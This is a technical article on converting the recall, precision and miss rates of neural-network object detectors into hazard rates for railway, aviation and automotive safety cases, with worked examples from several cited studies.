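# Linking Safety-Case Failure Rates to the Precision, Recall and Miss Rate of Neural-Network Object Detectors

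## Safety targets and detector metrics

An object detector is a program that locates certain kinds of object in an image, such as pedestrians, vehicles, signs or a fallen tree on a railway track. Nearly all current detectors are neural networks, which learn the task from large sets of example images. In cars, driverless trains and taxiing aircraft, detectors are part of systems that brake or raise an alarm when something is in the way.

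The people who approve a system that relies on an object detector want to know how often it will fail dangerously, usually per hour of operation or per flight. The people who build the detector measure the share of objects it finds in a set of test images (recall) and the share of its detections that are real (precision). Converting between these metrics and a failure rate requires further facts about the system and the places where it runs.

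### Safety cases, hazards and tolerable rates

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The UK Ministry of Defence guidance *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (ASEMS, 2024) takes its definition from a British defence standard: "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. The evidence can be test results, analysis, operating history or expert judgement. The draft of CENELEC's *EN 50129:2026* (2026), the European standard for electronic railway signalling systems, defines a safety case more narrowly, as a documented demonstration that a product complies with its specified safety requirements. Such a demonstration is only as good as the requirements, so ASEMS also calls for evidence that they are valid.

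CENELEC defines a hazard as a condition that can lead to an accident, and an accident as an unintended event that results in harm. If a train's detector fails to report a person on the track, that failure is a hazard. A collision would be the accident, but the person may step aside in time. The tolerable hazard rate is the highest acceptable frequency of a hazard, usually per operating hour. Under an older CENELEC report, *Railway applications* (2007, withdrawn in 2018), the railway authority lists the hazards and derives a tolerable rate for each from its criteria for tolerable risk. The supplier then analyses the causes of each hazard and divides the rate among functions, subsystems and pieces of equipment. A detector comes near the end of this process, so it receives only a share of the original rate.

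*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4 Freight Trains* (2023) defines the hazard for a driverless freight train's detector as the module signalling "no obstacle" when an obstacle is present. It uses the tolerable hazard rate for safety integrity level 3, the second strictest of four grades in the railway standards, on the grounds that a freight train's collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train's.

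Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, describes a quantitative safety objective in aviation as an upper limit on the average probability of an adverse event per flight, usually normalised by hours or another measure of exposure. Aviation engineers use the term "failure conditions" for hazards. The more severe the effect, the smaller the permitted probability. For a failure condition with only minor effects, the limit is $10^{-3}$ per flight hour.

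Until now, Pai explains, aviation has applied such numbers only to hardware. For software, the guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities and require rigorous development instead, because they treat a software fault as a mistake that developers should find and remove. A neural network doesn't fit this approach well. Even a flawless implementation gives wrong answers on some images it wasn't trained on, and developers can measure how often this happens.

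### What a detector outputs, and how to score it

For each image, a detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a class (such as "pedestrian") and a confidence score, typically between 0 and 1. The score ranks the detections, but it is not necessarily the probability that the object is there. The developer sets a score threshold, and the system accepts only the boxes that score above it.

To evaluate the detector, people first draw boxes by hand around the objects in a set of test images. A program then compares the detector's boxes with these labelled ones. The usual measure of agreement is the intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

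$$\text{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{\text{area}(A \cap B)}{\text{area}(A \cup B)}$$

If a labelled pedestrian's box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and a predicted box of the same size lies 10 pixels to the side, the boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6.

A detection counts as a true positive (TP) if it meets three conditions (*A novel method for object detection using deep learning and CAD models*, 2021): its score exceeds the score threshold, its class matches the label, and its IoU with the labelled box exceeds a second threshold, often 0.5. A labelled object with no matching detection is a false negative (FN), or miss, and a detection with no matching object is a false positive (FP). Matching is normally one-to-one, as in *Benchmarking pig detection and tracking under diverse and challenging conditions* (2025), so a second box on the same pedestrian is also a false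 positive.

These counts depend on the matching rule as well as on the detector. If the predicted box in the example lay 20 pixels to the side instead of 10, the IoU would fall to one third. The evaluation would then record one miss and one false positive, even though the detector had responded to the pedestrian in roughly the right place. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (Ceccarelli and Montecchi, 2022) uses a different rule, which is common for detectors that locate vehicles in three dimensions. Under this rule, a detection matches if its centre lies within a set distance of the labelled centre, so the resulting recall figures are not comparable with those based on IoU.

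A higher intersection over union (IoU) does not necessarily mean more safety. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (Cheng, Schuster and Burton, 2021) compares a predicted box that has a high IoU but leaves out part of a pedestrian's body with an oversized box that has a low IoU but covers the whole person. A vehicle that avoids the predicted boxes with no extra margin could hit the pedestrian in the first case but not in the second.

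### Recall, miss rate, precision and false alarm rate

Four metrics follow from the counts:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN} \qquad \text{miss rate} = 1 - \text{recall} = \frac{FN}{TP + FN}$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} \qquad \text{false alarm rate} = \frac{FP}{\text{images, or operating hours}}$$

Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and the miss rate (also called the false negative rate) is the share it misses. Precision is the share of detections that correspond to real objects. The false alarm rate has to be expressed per image or per unit of time because object detection has no usable count of true negatives. As Ceccarelli and Montecchi point out, any image contains infinitely many boxes that a detector should not report, so one can't calculate the share it correctly left out.

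Suppose that 1,000 test images contain 400 labelled pedestrians, and that the detector outputs 420 boxes above the score threshold, of which 380 match a pedestrian. Then TP = 380, FN = 20 and FP = 40. Recall is 380/400 = 95%, the miss rate is 5%, precision is 380/420 or about 90%, and the false alarm rate is 0.04 per image. A precision of 90% sounds comfortable. But a camera that delivers ten images a second delivers 36,000 an hour, and at 0.04 per image that makes 1,440 false detections every hour, if the road resembles the test set. (Precision also shifts with how common the objects are, which the false alarm rate per image avoids to a large extent.)

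All four values belong to one score threshold. A lower threshold lets more boxes through, which normally raises recall and lowers precision. Researchers who compare detectors don't want to commit themselves to a threshold, so they sweep it over its whole range, plot precision against recall and report the area under the curve, called average precision (AP). Ceccarelli and Montecchi write it as a sum over thresholds,

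$$AP = \sum_n (R_n - R_{n-1})\,P_n$$

where $R_n$ and $P_n$ are recall and precision at the $n$-th threshold. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of this figure over all object classes, as *A Survey of Modern Deep Learning based Object Detection Models* (2021) defines it. Many evaluations average once more. The main measure in *The Big Data Myth* (2023), which comes from the COCO image-recognition challenge, takes the mean over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

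That's a reasonable way to rank detectors, but a poor way to describe one in service, where the system runs at a single threshold and so at a single point on the curve. For example, suppose detector A never raises a false alarm but never exceeds 80% recall, however low the threshold, while detector B reaches 100% recall with a precision of 80% throughout. Both have an AP of 0.8. At its lowest threshold, B finds every object, while A misses at least one in five at any threshold. AP doesn't show this difference, which matters greatly for a train that must not run into people.

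### Why 99% recall is not a hazard rate

Recall cannot be compared directly with a safety target, even when it is measured at the exact threshold in use, because the two have different units. A safety target limits dangerous events per hour or per flight, while recall is the share of labelled objects that the detector finds in a chosen set of images. Pai finds the relationship between the two often unclear, and Cheng and colleagues call the connection between standard metrics and safety very obscure.

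The link between them is the encounter: one occasion on which an object is present that the system must detect. (Reliability engineers call this a demand.) An encounter lasts for some time and usually yields many images. A missed encounter is one in which the system never confirms the object in time to act safely. If $\lambda$ is the number of encounters per hour and $q$ the probability that the system misses one, then

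$$\text{hazard rate} = \lambda \times q$$

Recall per image is not in this formula, but it affects $q$, as do the number of images per encounter, the rule the system uses to confirm an object, and how strongly misses in successive images are correlated. In the table, recall per image is fixed at 99% and the other factors vary. One column is for a train that meets an obstacle once every 1,000 hours, and the other is for a car that meets ten pedestrians an hour in its path.

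| Images and confirmation rule | Probability of a missed encounter | Train, missed encounters per hour | Car, missed encounters per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image per encounter | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.1 |
| 12 images, all 12 must show a detection, misses independent | 0.11 | 0.00011 | 1.1 |
| 12 images, 6 detections suffice, misses independent | 8 × 10⁻¹² | 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 8 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 12 images, 6 detections suffice, an object missed once is missed every time | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.1 |

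The same 99% recall is compatible with anything from about one missed encounter an hour to one in a hundred trillion hours. The tiny rates in the third row are not credible, because successive video frames are nearly identical and a pedestrian in dark clothes at night may be invisible to the detector in all of them. The last two rows have the same recall and the same rule, but their rates differ by a factor of more than a billion solely because of an assumption about dependence between frames.

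How the system reacts also determines how many images arrive before it is too late. Pai works with a system that warns pilots when the aircraft taxis towards a no-entry sign. The aircraft moves at up to 15.4 metres per second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the pilot needs 3 seconds to react, and the system has to detect a sign from at most 85 metres away. The aircraft travels about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and about 20 while braking. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, in which a detection is still useful, enough for 12 images. A faster aircraft or a slower pilot would leave fewer. A detection after this window does not improve safety, even though an image-by-image evaluation would count it as a success.

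The example also shows that a safety target and a detector metric can be consistent even when their values look very different. The safety assessment allows the detection function a failure probability of $4 \times 10^{-4}$ per flight, and since an aircraft meets two such signs per flight on average, Pai halves this to $2 \times 10^{-4}$. (Pai still calls the halved figure "per flight", but dividing by signs per flight makes it a probability per sign.) The system must therefore confirm 99.98% of signs. Yet the network itself needs a recall of only 90% per image, because six detections among the 12 images are enough to confirm a sign. The calculation treats the images as independent. Pai concedes that they aren't, and argues that the assumption may be used to set the requirement but not to verify that the system meets it.

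Then there is the dataset. Pai defines a model's probability of failure as a sum over all possible inputs,

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr(x)$$

where $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ is 1 if the model $f$ gets input $x$ wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and $\Pr(x)$ is how often that input occurs in use. The model determines only the first factor. If a detector finds 99% of pedestrians by day and 80% by night, its recall is 98% on a test set with 5% night-time pedestrians and 93% on one with 30%, with no change to the detector at all. So a recall figure has meaning for safety only relative to the operational design domain, the places, weather, light and speeds in which the system is meant to work. Cheng and colleagues ask that the data be a good approximation of that domain. Benchmark collections, which researchers assemble to compare detectors, come with no such guarantee for any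 particular railway or airport.

To get from a target to evidence, engineers first name the hazard and its tolerable rate, then divide that rate by the expected number of encounters per hour to get the tolerable probability of a missed encounter. Next, they decide which detection errors can cause a missed encounter, and use the number of images per encounter and the confirmation rule to calculate the recall per image the detector needs. They then look for a score threshold that reaches this recall with an acceptable number of false alarms. If no threshold does, they add a second detector. After that, they test on enough independent encounters to support the claim, keep checking the rates in service, and document every step and its assumptions in the safety case.

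## Setting the tolerable probability of a missed encounter

The tolerable miss probability of a detector depends on the acceptable frequency of a hazard per hour, per flight or per kilometre, which the detector's developers usually don't choose. The railway, aviation and car industries set this frequency in different ways, and their results differ by several orders of magnitude.

### Where the target numbers come from

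On European railways, each safety integrity level (SIL) has its own tolerable hazard rate. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) applies the SIL 3 rate to a driverless freight train. That rate is $10^{-7}$ per hour, or one hazard in ten million operating hours. A fleet of 1,000 trains that each run 5,000 hours a year would accumulate ten million hours every two years.

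This figure is provisional. The railway standards don't yet cover driverless trains, so Gleirscher and colleagues rely on earlier research. One project they cite considers SIL 3 the strictest level that should apply, and describes conditions under which a weaker one might be enough. The order of magnitude still fits European law. A European Commission (2015) regulation on railway risk assessment defines a failure as "improbable" if it occurs at most $10^{-7}$ times per operating hour, and "highly improbable" at $10^{-9}$ or less. It also defines a critical accident as one that typically affects a small number of people and kills at least one. A collision between a freight train and a person on the track would usually fit this definition.

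Under the same regulation, engineers must estimate a risk explicitly if neither a recognised code of practice nor comparison with a similar system covers the hazard. Neural-network detectors have no complete code of practice on the railways. In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) point out that current standards do not explain how to verify components whose behaviour depends on training as well as programming. They restrict their case to trains running at up to 120 km/h because they know of no reliable failure probabilities for camera-based detection at higher speeds.

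Aviation engineers start from the severity of a failure's effect. Pai assigns a limit of $10^{-3}$ per flight hour to minor failure conditions, which slightly reduce safety margins or slightly increase the crew's workload. The strictest limits come from accident statistics. According to *Regulatory Article 1230*, a UK military aviation rule, crashes from technical causes historically occurred about once in $10^7$ flying hours, and a large commercial aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause one. Dividing this rate equally among them gives each a limit of $10^{-9}$ per flying hour. The calculation preserves the safety level that aircraft had already reached and involves no separate judgement about how many deaths are tolerable.

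Pai's detector of no-entry signs has a target 10,000 times looser than the freight train's, mainly because the pilot is supposed to see the sign anyway. The warning system only helps if the pilot is distracted. The same detector in an aircraft that taxied without a pilot would presumably fall into a stricter class.

For road vehicles, ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise although nothing is broken, such as a camera system that overlooks a pedestrian in low sun. It leaves the choice of number to the developer. As Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, explain, the developer first sets an acceptance criterion, which is the highest acceptable rate of harm. The developer then translates it into one or more validation targets, which are pass marks for particular tests, such as a distance to drive without a dangerous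 event. ISO 21448 lists several principles that can justify the criterion:

- Under "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), developers keep reducing the risk until further measures are no longer feasible at a reasonable cost.
- Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) compares the added risk with the death rate of the age group that is least likely to die, and permits only a small addition to it.
- Under the French principle GAMAB ("globally at least as good"), a new system must be at least as safe overall as comparable systems already in use.
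- A positive risk balance requires the system to prevent more harm than it causes.

These principles can lead to different tolerable probabilities of a missed encounter for the same detector. GAMAB becomes stricter as existing systems improve, and ALARP does when a better sensor becomes cheap. A positive risk balance permits a new kind of accident if the system prevents enough accidents of the old kind. The aviation calculation resembles GAMAB because it uses past safety as the benchmark.

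ISO 21448 works through an example for automatic emergency braking in which the hazard is a false alarm that makes the car brake, so that another car hits it from behind. The criterion is that unintended braking must not happen more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Suppose a country's vehicles drive 600 billion kilometres a year and have 60,000 rear-end collisions. Then unintended braking may happen at most once in 10 million kilometres, or once in 200,000 hours at an average of 50 km/h. Betschinske and colleagues note that this limit is strict because not every unintended braking causes a collision, but lenient because emergency braking doesn't prevent every rear-end collision. If it prevents only half of them, an actual positive risk balance should allow only half that rate of unintended braking.

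### The quantitative risk norm

A single number for "harm" puts a bruise and a death in the same account. In the method that Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, propose for automated driving, developers define several consequence classes, from frightened pedestrians and dented bodywork up to fatalities, and set a maximum frequency for each. They then divide all possible incidents into types, so that every conceivable incident belongs to exactly one type. Each type contributes to one or more classes, and the contributions to a class must not exceed its limit:

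$$\sum_{k} f_{j,k} \le f_j^{\text{acceptable}} \quad \text{for every consequence class } j$$

where $f_{j,k}$ is the frequency with which incidents of type $k$ have consequences of class $j$.

One of their incident types is a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist at less than 10 km/h. In their (invented) figures, 70% of these collisions cause light injuries and 30% cause moderate ones. If the limit for moderate injuries is $10^{-6}$ per hour and faster collisions already account for $7 \times 10^{-7}$, that leaves $3 \times 10^{-7}$ for the slow ones, which may therefore happen up to $10^{-6}$ times per hour. At that rate, they would also cause $7 \times 10^{-7}$ light injuries per hour, which have to fit within the limit for light injuries. The permitted frequency of the incident type becomes the engineers' safety goal.

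This helps with detectors because the targets can differ by type of object and speed of impact, and developers can break down recall the same way. It also makes ethical choices explicit. Warg and colleagues give the example of a design that stays within its total limit for fatalities by allotting all of them to children, because children are harder to detect than adults. Hardly anybody would accept that design. The method doesn't settle how high the limits should be, which Warg and colleagues leave to society and the state of the art.

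### Dividing the target among components

Engineers usually draw a fault tree to divide a target among the detector, cameras, computers, brakes and everything else that can cause the same hazard. The hazard is at the top, with its possible causes below it. The probabilities of the causes add if any one cause is enough (to a good approximation, when they are small), and multiply if the hazard needs all of them and they are independent.

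The freight train's detection module has two channels and a component that compares their outputs. One branch of its fault tree covers cases in which the channels disagree and the comparing component mishandles the disagreement. The other covers cases in which both channels miss the obstacle at once, because of sensor faults or because they misinterpret the images. Gleirscher and colleagues leave out design errors in the ordinary hardware and software because they assume developers build these to the strictest level, SIL 4. In their calculation, misinterpreted images account for nearly all of the hazard rate, while faults in the sensors and the comparing component make no significant contribution. Nearly all of the tolerable hazard rate should therefore be allocated to misinterpretation.

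The exact split of the $10^{-7}$ per hour is fairly unimportant because other inputs to the calculation are uncertain by factors of ten or more. If the image-interpretation software gets 80% of it instead of all of it, its target only falls to $8 \times 10^{-8}$ per hour.

Misses and false alarms, on the other hand, need separate budgets, because they have different consequences and different units. A miss can only happen when an object is there, so its probability applies per encounter. False alarms mostly arise when the way is clear, so their frequency applies per hour. If $B_{\text{miss}}$ and $B_{\text{false}}$ are the two budgets, the system has to meet two conditions:

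$$\lambda \, q \, b \le B_{\text{miss}} \qquad\qquad f \, c \le B_{\text{false}}$$

As before, $\lambda$ is the encounter rate and $q$ is the probability of a miss, while $b$ is the probability that no other barrier prevents the accident. For false alarms, $f$ is the number of false reactions per hour and $c$ is the probability that a false reaction causes harm. In the braking example, $c$ depends mainly on how often another vehicle is following closely and how often its driver then fails to react. If these figures are 20% and 5%, $c$ is 1%, and the tolerable rate of unintended braking rises from once in 10 million kilometres to once in 100,000 kilometres.

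Pai does not set separate budgets for misses and false alerts. His fault tree for the sign warning splits a malfunction into an alert without a sign and a sign without an alert. The two can't happen together, so their probabilities add up, and the sum has to fit into one budget. But Pai then studies only situations in which a sign is present and gives the whole budget to misses, leaving none for false alerts. He acknowledges that the resulting requirements are too optimistic. With an equal split, the tolerable probability of missing a sign would fall from $2 \times 10^{-4}$ to $10^{-4}$.

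The freight-train analysis sets no limit on false alarms because it treats stopping the train as safe. That is reasonable for the collision hazard, but a detector could then meet the safety target no matter how often it stopped the train unnecessarily.

### From a rate per hour to a probability per encounter

In $T$ hours of operation, a system meets $\lambda T$ objects on average. It misses $\lambda T q$ of them, and in $\lambda T q b$ cases nothing else prevents the accident either. Dividing by $T$ gives

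$$\text{accident rate} = \lambda \times q \times b, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q_{\text{tolerable}} = \frac{\text{tolerable rate}}{\lambda \times b}$$

With $b = 1$, this is the hazard-rate formula $\lambda \times q$. ISO 21448 contains a more general form of the same product, the frequency of a triggering condition times the probability of a dangerous response to it. The European Commission regulation defines a barrier as a technical, operational or organisational measure outside the system under assessment that reduces the frequency of a hazard or the severity of its consequences. Fences, horns and track workers' lookouts would all qualify. A pedestrian who jumps aside isn't such a measure, but is counted the same way in the formula.

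For the freight train, Gleirscher and colleagues assume two encounters every 24 hours, or 0.083 per hour. With no credit for other barriers,

$$q_{\text{tolerable}} = \frac{10^{-7}}{(2/24) \times 1} = 1.2 \times 10^{-6}$$

The system can be allowed to miss only about one obstacle in 830,000. A train that meets two obstacles a day would take more than a thousand years to meet that many. If each channel of a two-channel detection module misses 4% of obstacles and the two fail independently, the module misses 0.16%. The hazard rate is then $1.3 \times 10^{-4}$ per hour, about 1,300 times the tolerable rate. (The paper prints $6 \times 10^{-5}$ for this step, but its own inputs give the higher figure.) Because one module is not enough, the paper's design combines three.

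The tolerable miss probability changes as follows with the encounter rate and the credit for other barriers, for the same target of $10^{-7}$ per hour:

| Encounters | No other barrier ($b = 1$) | Other barriers stop 90% ($b = 0.1$) | Other barriers stop 99% ($b = 0.01$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 hours | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻³ | 1 × 10⁻² |
| Two a day | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
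| One an hour | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Ten an hour | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

A tenfold change in any input has the same mathematical effect, but the encounter rate matters most in practice because it can vary most. It could easily differ by a factor of a thousand between a fenced freight line and a line with many level crossings.

The rate also depends on what counts as an encounter. The figure of two a day includes both real obstacles and times when the sensors deliver degraded images, such as in fog. The vehicle's driving style also affects the rate. Warg and colleagues point out that if developers set the threshold for uncomfortable braking at 3 metres per second squared, an automated car will keep its distance and rarely need to brake harder than 4. Encounter statistics from human drivers may therefore be too high or too low for an automated vehicle, and a change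 to its driving style can invalidate them.

One reason credit for barriers can be hard to justify is that the same barrier may be counted twice. Pai's sign detector has a loose target because the safety assessment has already taken the pilot into account. Multiplying by the probability that the pilot also misses the sign would count the pilot twice. The railway figure is ambiguous in a similar way, because Gleirscher and colleagues justify it by the harm from a collision but apply it to the detector's failure to report an obstacle. Before taking credit for people stepping aside, an engineer has to check whether the target refers to the collision or to the failure to report.

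The other reason is dependence. The factor $b$ has to be the probability that the other barriers fail *given* that the detector has missed the object, and misses tend to happen when the other barriers are weak too. Suppose that 95% of encounters take place in clear weather, where the detector misses one in 10 million and other barriers fail 10% of the time. The remaining 5% take place in fog, where it misses one in 50,000 and nothing else helps. With average values for $q$ and $b$, two encounters a day give an accident rate of $1.3 \times 10^{-8}$ per hour. The correct calculation adds up the conditions separately,

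$$\text{accident rate} = \sum_i \lambda_i \, q_i \, b_i$$

and gives $8.4 \times 10^{-8}$, more than six times as much. Almost all of it comes from the fog.

### A motorway model

Popov, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures*, put road data into a more detailed version of this calculation. Their model moves a car at random between states of normal driving, a recognised hazard, an overlooked hazard, a hazard recognised late, a false alarm and, finally, an accident. They took the encounter rate from drone recordings of German motorways at speeds of 100 to 130 km/h. They defined a hazard as any situation in which two vehicles could collide within 5 seconds if the front one braked and the rear one accelerated moderately. By this definition, a new hazard arises about 18 seconds after the last one ends, a rate of 197.4 per hour.

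If the car overlooks one hazard in 10,000, the model gives an almost 2% probability of an accident within 9,100 hours of driving. The simple formula gives the same result. At the low end of Popov and colleagues' assumptions, an overlooked hazard has a probability of about $1.1 \times 10^{-4}$ of leading to an accident. The accident rate is then $197.4 \times 10^{-4} \times 1.1 \times 10^{-4} = 2.2 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour, which gives a probability of about 2% over 9,100 hours.

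The car's target is one severe accident in $10^5$ hours, which is taken as the performance of a human driver. To meet it, the car could miss about one hazard in 2,200. This is nearly 400 times the freight train's tolerable miss probability, although the car meets hazards over 2,000 times as often. The car can miss a larger share mainly because only about one in 9,000 missed hazards ends in an accident, but also because its target is 100 times looser. Most of the car's hazards are ordinary motorway traffic with small gaps. The two miss probabilities are therefore not comparable, and meeting one is no evidence that a detector meets the other.

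The model also contains a term that the simple formula lacks. Even a hazard that the car recognises at once can end in an accident, if the reaction fails. With $r$ as the probability of that,

$$\text{accident rate} = \lambda \left[\, q\,b + (1-q)\,r \,\right]$$

At 197.4 hazards per hour, $r = 10^{-6}$ contributes $2 \times 10^{-4}$ accidents per hour, about 90 times as much as the misses. In the model, the probability of an accident within 9,100 hours then exceeds 80%. When encounters are this frequent, a better detector helps little unless the system also reacts almost perfectly to what it detects.

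Two other results deserve less weight because they depend on modelling assumptions. Popov and colleagues found that how long a hazard stays overlooked hardly matters. This follows from their model, which assigns the same probability of an accident to a miss regardless of its duration. On a real road, a car that notices an obstacle two seconds late has less room to brake. Popov and colleagues also found that false alarms barely affect safety, but they assumed that false alarms are rare and that at most one in 100,000 causes an accident. False alarms could matter more with a detector that often makes the car brake unnecessarily.

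### Whether deterministic software can have a failure probability

A serious objection to all of this arithmetic is that it treats a miss as a matter of chance. A trained network with fixed parameters is deterministic, so if it misses a pedestrian in a particular image, it will miss her in that image every time. Nor does it wear out as a relay does. On this view, a miss is a design error, which doesn't occur at a rate because it is either in the software or not.

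This is why avionics standards assign software a development assurance level instead of a failure probability. The level requires more rigorous development when a failure would have worse consequences. Recommended practice for aviation fault trees likewise allows only hardware failures as basic causes. The railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy as protection against random hardware faults only, as Gleirscher and colleagues note, so adding a second neural network would not count as protection under that standard.

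Pai accepts that the network is deterministic but replies that the randomness comes from the inputs. Nobody knows which images the camera will capture on the next trip, but some occur more often than others. He therefore defines failure probability as a sum over possible inputs.

The probability of a missed encounter depends on both the detector and the railway line where it is used. For example, a detector might miss people on the track whenever low sun shines straight into the camera, and never otherwise. If this happens in one encounter in 10,000, the miss probability is $10^{-4}$, although nothing in the detector is random. On an east–west line where it happens in one encounter in 500, the same detector has a miss probability of $2 \times 10^{-3}$.

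The reply therefore holds only under certain conditions. Developers have to know how often each kind of input occurs in the operational design domain, including rare and abnormal ones, and their test data have to reflect these frequencies. The frequencies have to stay stable for as long as the claim applies, so new rolling stock, a changed timetable or a few snowy winters may invalidate the claim. The system must keep inputs from outside the domain away from the network, or at least recognise them. The network must also stay unchanged, since retraining produces a different set of errors. Finally, Pai's argument assumes that the network has no memory, so its output depends only on the current image. A detector that carries information from one image to the next would need a distribution over whole sequences.

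The same argument gives conventional software a failure probability, because a bug also causes failures on a fixed set of inputs that occur with some frequency. Reliability researchers do calculate such probabilities. In practice, though, developers can usually remove an ordinary bug once they find it, and the old failure rate no longer applies. A neural network's errors are scattered over countless images that nobody can list in advance, and some will remain after any amount of training, so their frequency is worth knowing.

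The objection still applies to a common misuse of the numbers, which is squaring a network's failure probability to estimate how often two copies will fail together. This calculation assumes that the failures are independent. Random hardware faults in two cameras are largely independent, but two copies of a deterministic network will miss the same person in the same image.

Standards are moving towards Pai's position at different speeds. ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, allows a failure model that includes the remaining errors of machine learning, and Gleirscher and colleagues rely on it because the European railway standards don't allow one. Warg and colleagues would go further and set a single frequency budget covering every cause of an incident, whether a programming mistake, a broken part or a sensor at its limits. In aviation, Pai expects regulators to require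 numerical safety objectives for machine-learned components in addition to development assurance levels.

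## Deciding which detection errors are hazardous

To calculate a hazard rate, engineers need the probability $q$ that the system misses an encounter. Detector tests instead give them a count of objects missed across thousands of images, and many of those misses are harmless. For example, it does no harm if a car's detector overlooks a parked car 80 metres away in one image and finds it in the next, but a pedestrian ten metres ahead may die if the detector overlooks her for a full second.

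*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives an example from the KITTI driving dataset. A detector finds five of the nine objects in a street scene and makes no false detections, so recall is 56% and precision is 100%. Two of the four missed objects are dangerous, and one of them is a cyclist. Recall would be the same if all four were harmless. Researchers define an object's criticality as the need to perceive it in order to avoid danger. According to *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026), a vehicle that is behind the car and travelling in the opposite direction has no criticality.

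### Hazardous misperception patterns

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, start from the way the vehicle moves. Their template for safety arguments is called the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), and it is built on hazardous misperception patterns. A pattern consists of a driving scenario in which a wrong move would cause a crash, together with the sequences of perception errors that would cause that move. For example, a car is waiting to turn left at a junction. The wrong move is to set off in front of an oncoming car, and the errors are overlooking that car, or misjudging its position, over several frames. (A frame is one camera image or one scan by another sensor.)

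The template puts an upper limit on the probability that a randomly chosen frame is one in which the car crashes because of perception errors:

$$P(\text{crash}) \le \gamma_{\text{rest}} + \sum_i \gamma_{i,\text{scenario}} \times \gamma_{i,\text{pattern}} \times \gamma_{i,\text{crash}}$$

The three $\gamma$ factors for pattern $i$ are upper limits on how often the scenario occurs, how likely the detector is to produce the errors in it, and how likely a crash is if it does. Engineers also have to show that the scenario can't end in such a crash without the pattern. Including some harmless errors in a pattern only makes the overall limit higher than necessary, but leaving out dangerous errors makes it wrong.

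The term $\gamma_{\text{rest}}$ covers crashes that fit none of the patterns. Salay and colleagues suggest basing it on an American list of pre-crash situations that accounts for 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, which leaves 0.6%. As they acknowledge, this assumes that data on human drivers' crashes apply to automated cars. That's doubtful, since an automated car may crash in situations that people handle easily.

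Weather, light and crowding affect the detector, so the template splits the middle factor by condition:

$$\gamma_{i,\text{pattern}} = \sum_j P(\text{condition } j) \times P(\text{pattern } i \mid \text{condition } j)$$

Again, engineers insert upper limits for both probabilities. A "linking expression" then converts the error rate per frame into the probability of the whole pattern. The error rate comes from an ordinary test, restricted to frames from the right scenario and condition:

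$$m = \frac{\text{test frames with the hazardous error}}{\text{all test frames from this scenario and condition}}$$

If developers retrain the detector, they only have to measure these rates again. The scenarios and patterns stay the same.

Salay and colleagues analyze one pattern, in which a car approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h. The detector is PointPillars, a neural network that finds objects in scans from a lidar (a laser distance sensor). It processes ten frames a second and passes its detections to a tracker, which follows each object from frame to frame and drops it only after nine misses in a row.

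Once the tracker drops the stopped car, the approaching car stops braking and may even accelerate. In the worst case this begins 19.65 metres away, when the car has slowed to about 29 km/h. If it then accelerates for 0.48 seconds, it reaches 34 km/h with 15.5 metres left, just enough for an emergency stop. A longer interruption ends in a crash. In frames, 0.48 seconds is five, so with the nine that the tracker bridges, the detector has to miss the stopped car at least 14 times. The approach lasts at most 55 frames. If $p$ is the miss rate per frame and misses are independent, the linking expression is

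$$P(\text{at least 14 misses}) \le \sum_{l=14}^{55} \binom{55}{l}\, p^l (1-p)^{55-l}$$

The inputs and results for crowded scenes (more than ten objects within 40 metres) and all others are as follows:

| | Other scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames with a car ahead | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate per frame | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit on the miss rate (99% confidence) | 6.7% | 11.0% |
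| Upper limit on the probability of at least 14 misses | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Upper limit on the share of such scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |
| Contribution to the pattern's probability | 1.12 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.86 × 10⁻⁵ |

The contributions add up to $10^{-4}$. Salay and colleagues assume a stopped car at every junction and a junction every 500 metres, which makes 80 encounters an hour at 40 km/h. They also assume that every occurrence of the pattern ends in a crash. In the notation of the accident-rate formula, $\lambda q b = 80 \times 10^{-4} \times 1$, or one crash in 125 hours. (The paper states the same result as $2.2 \times 10^{-7}$ per frame.)

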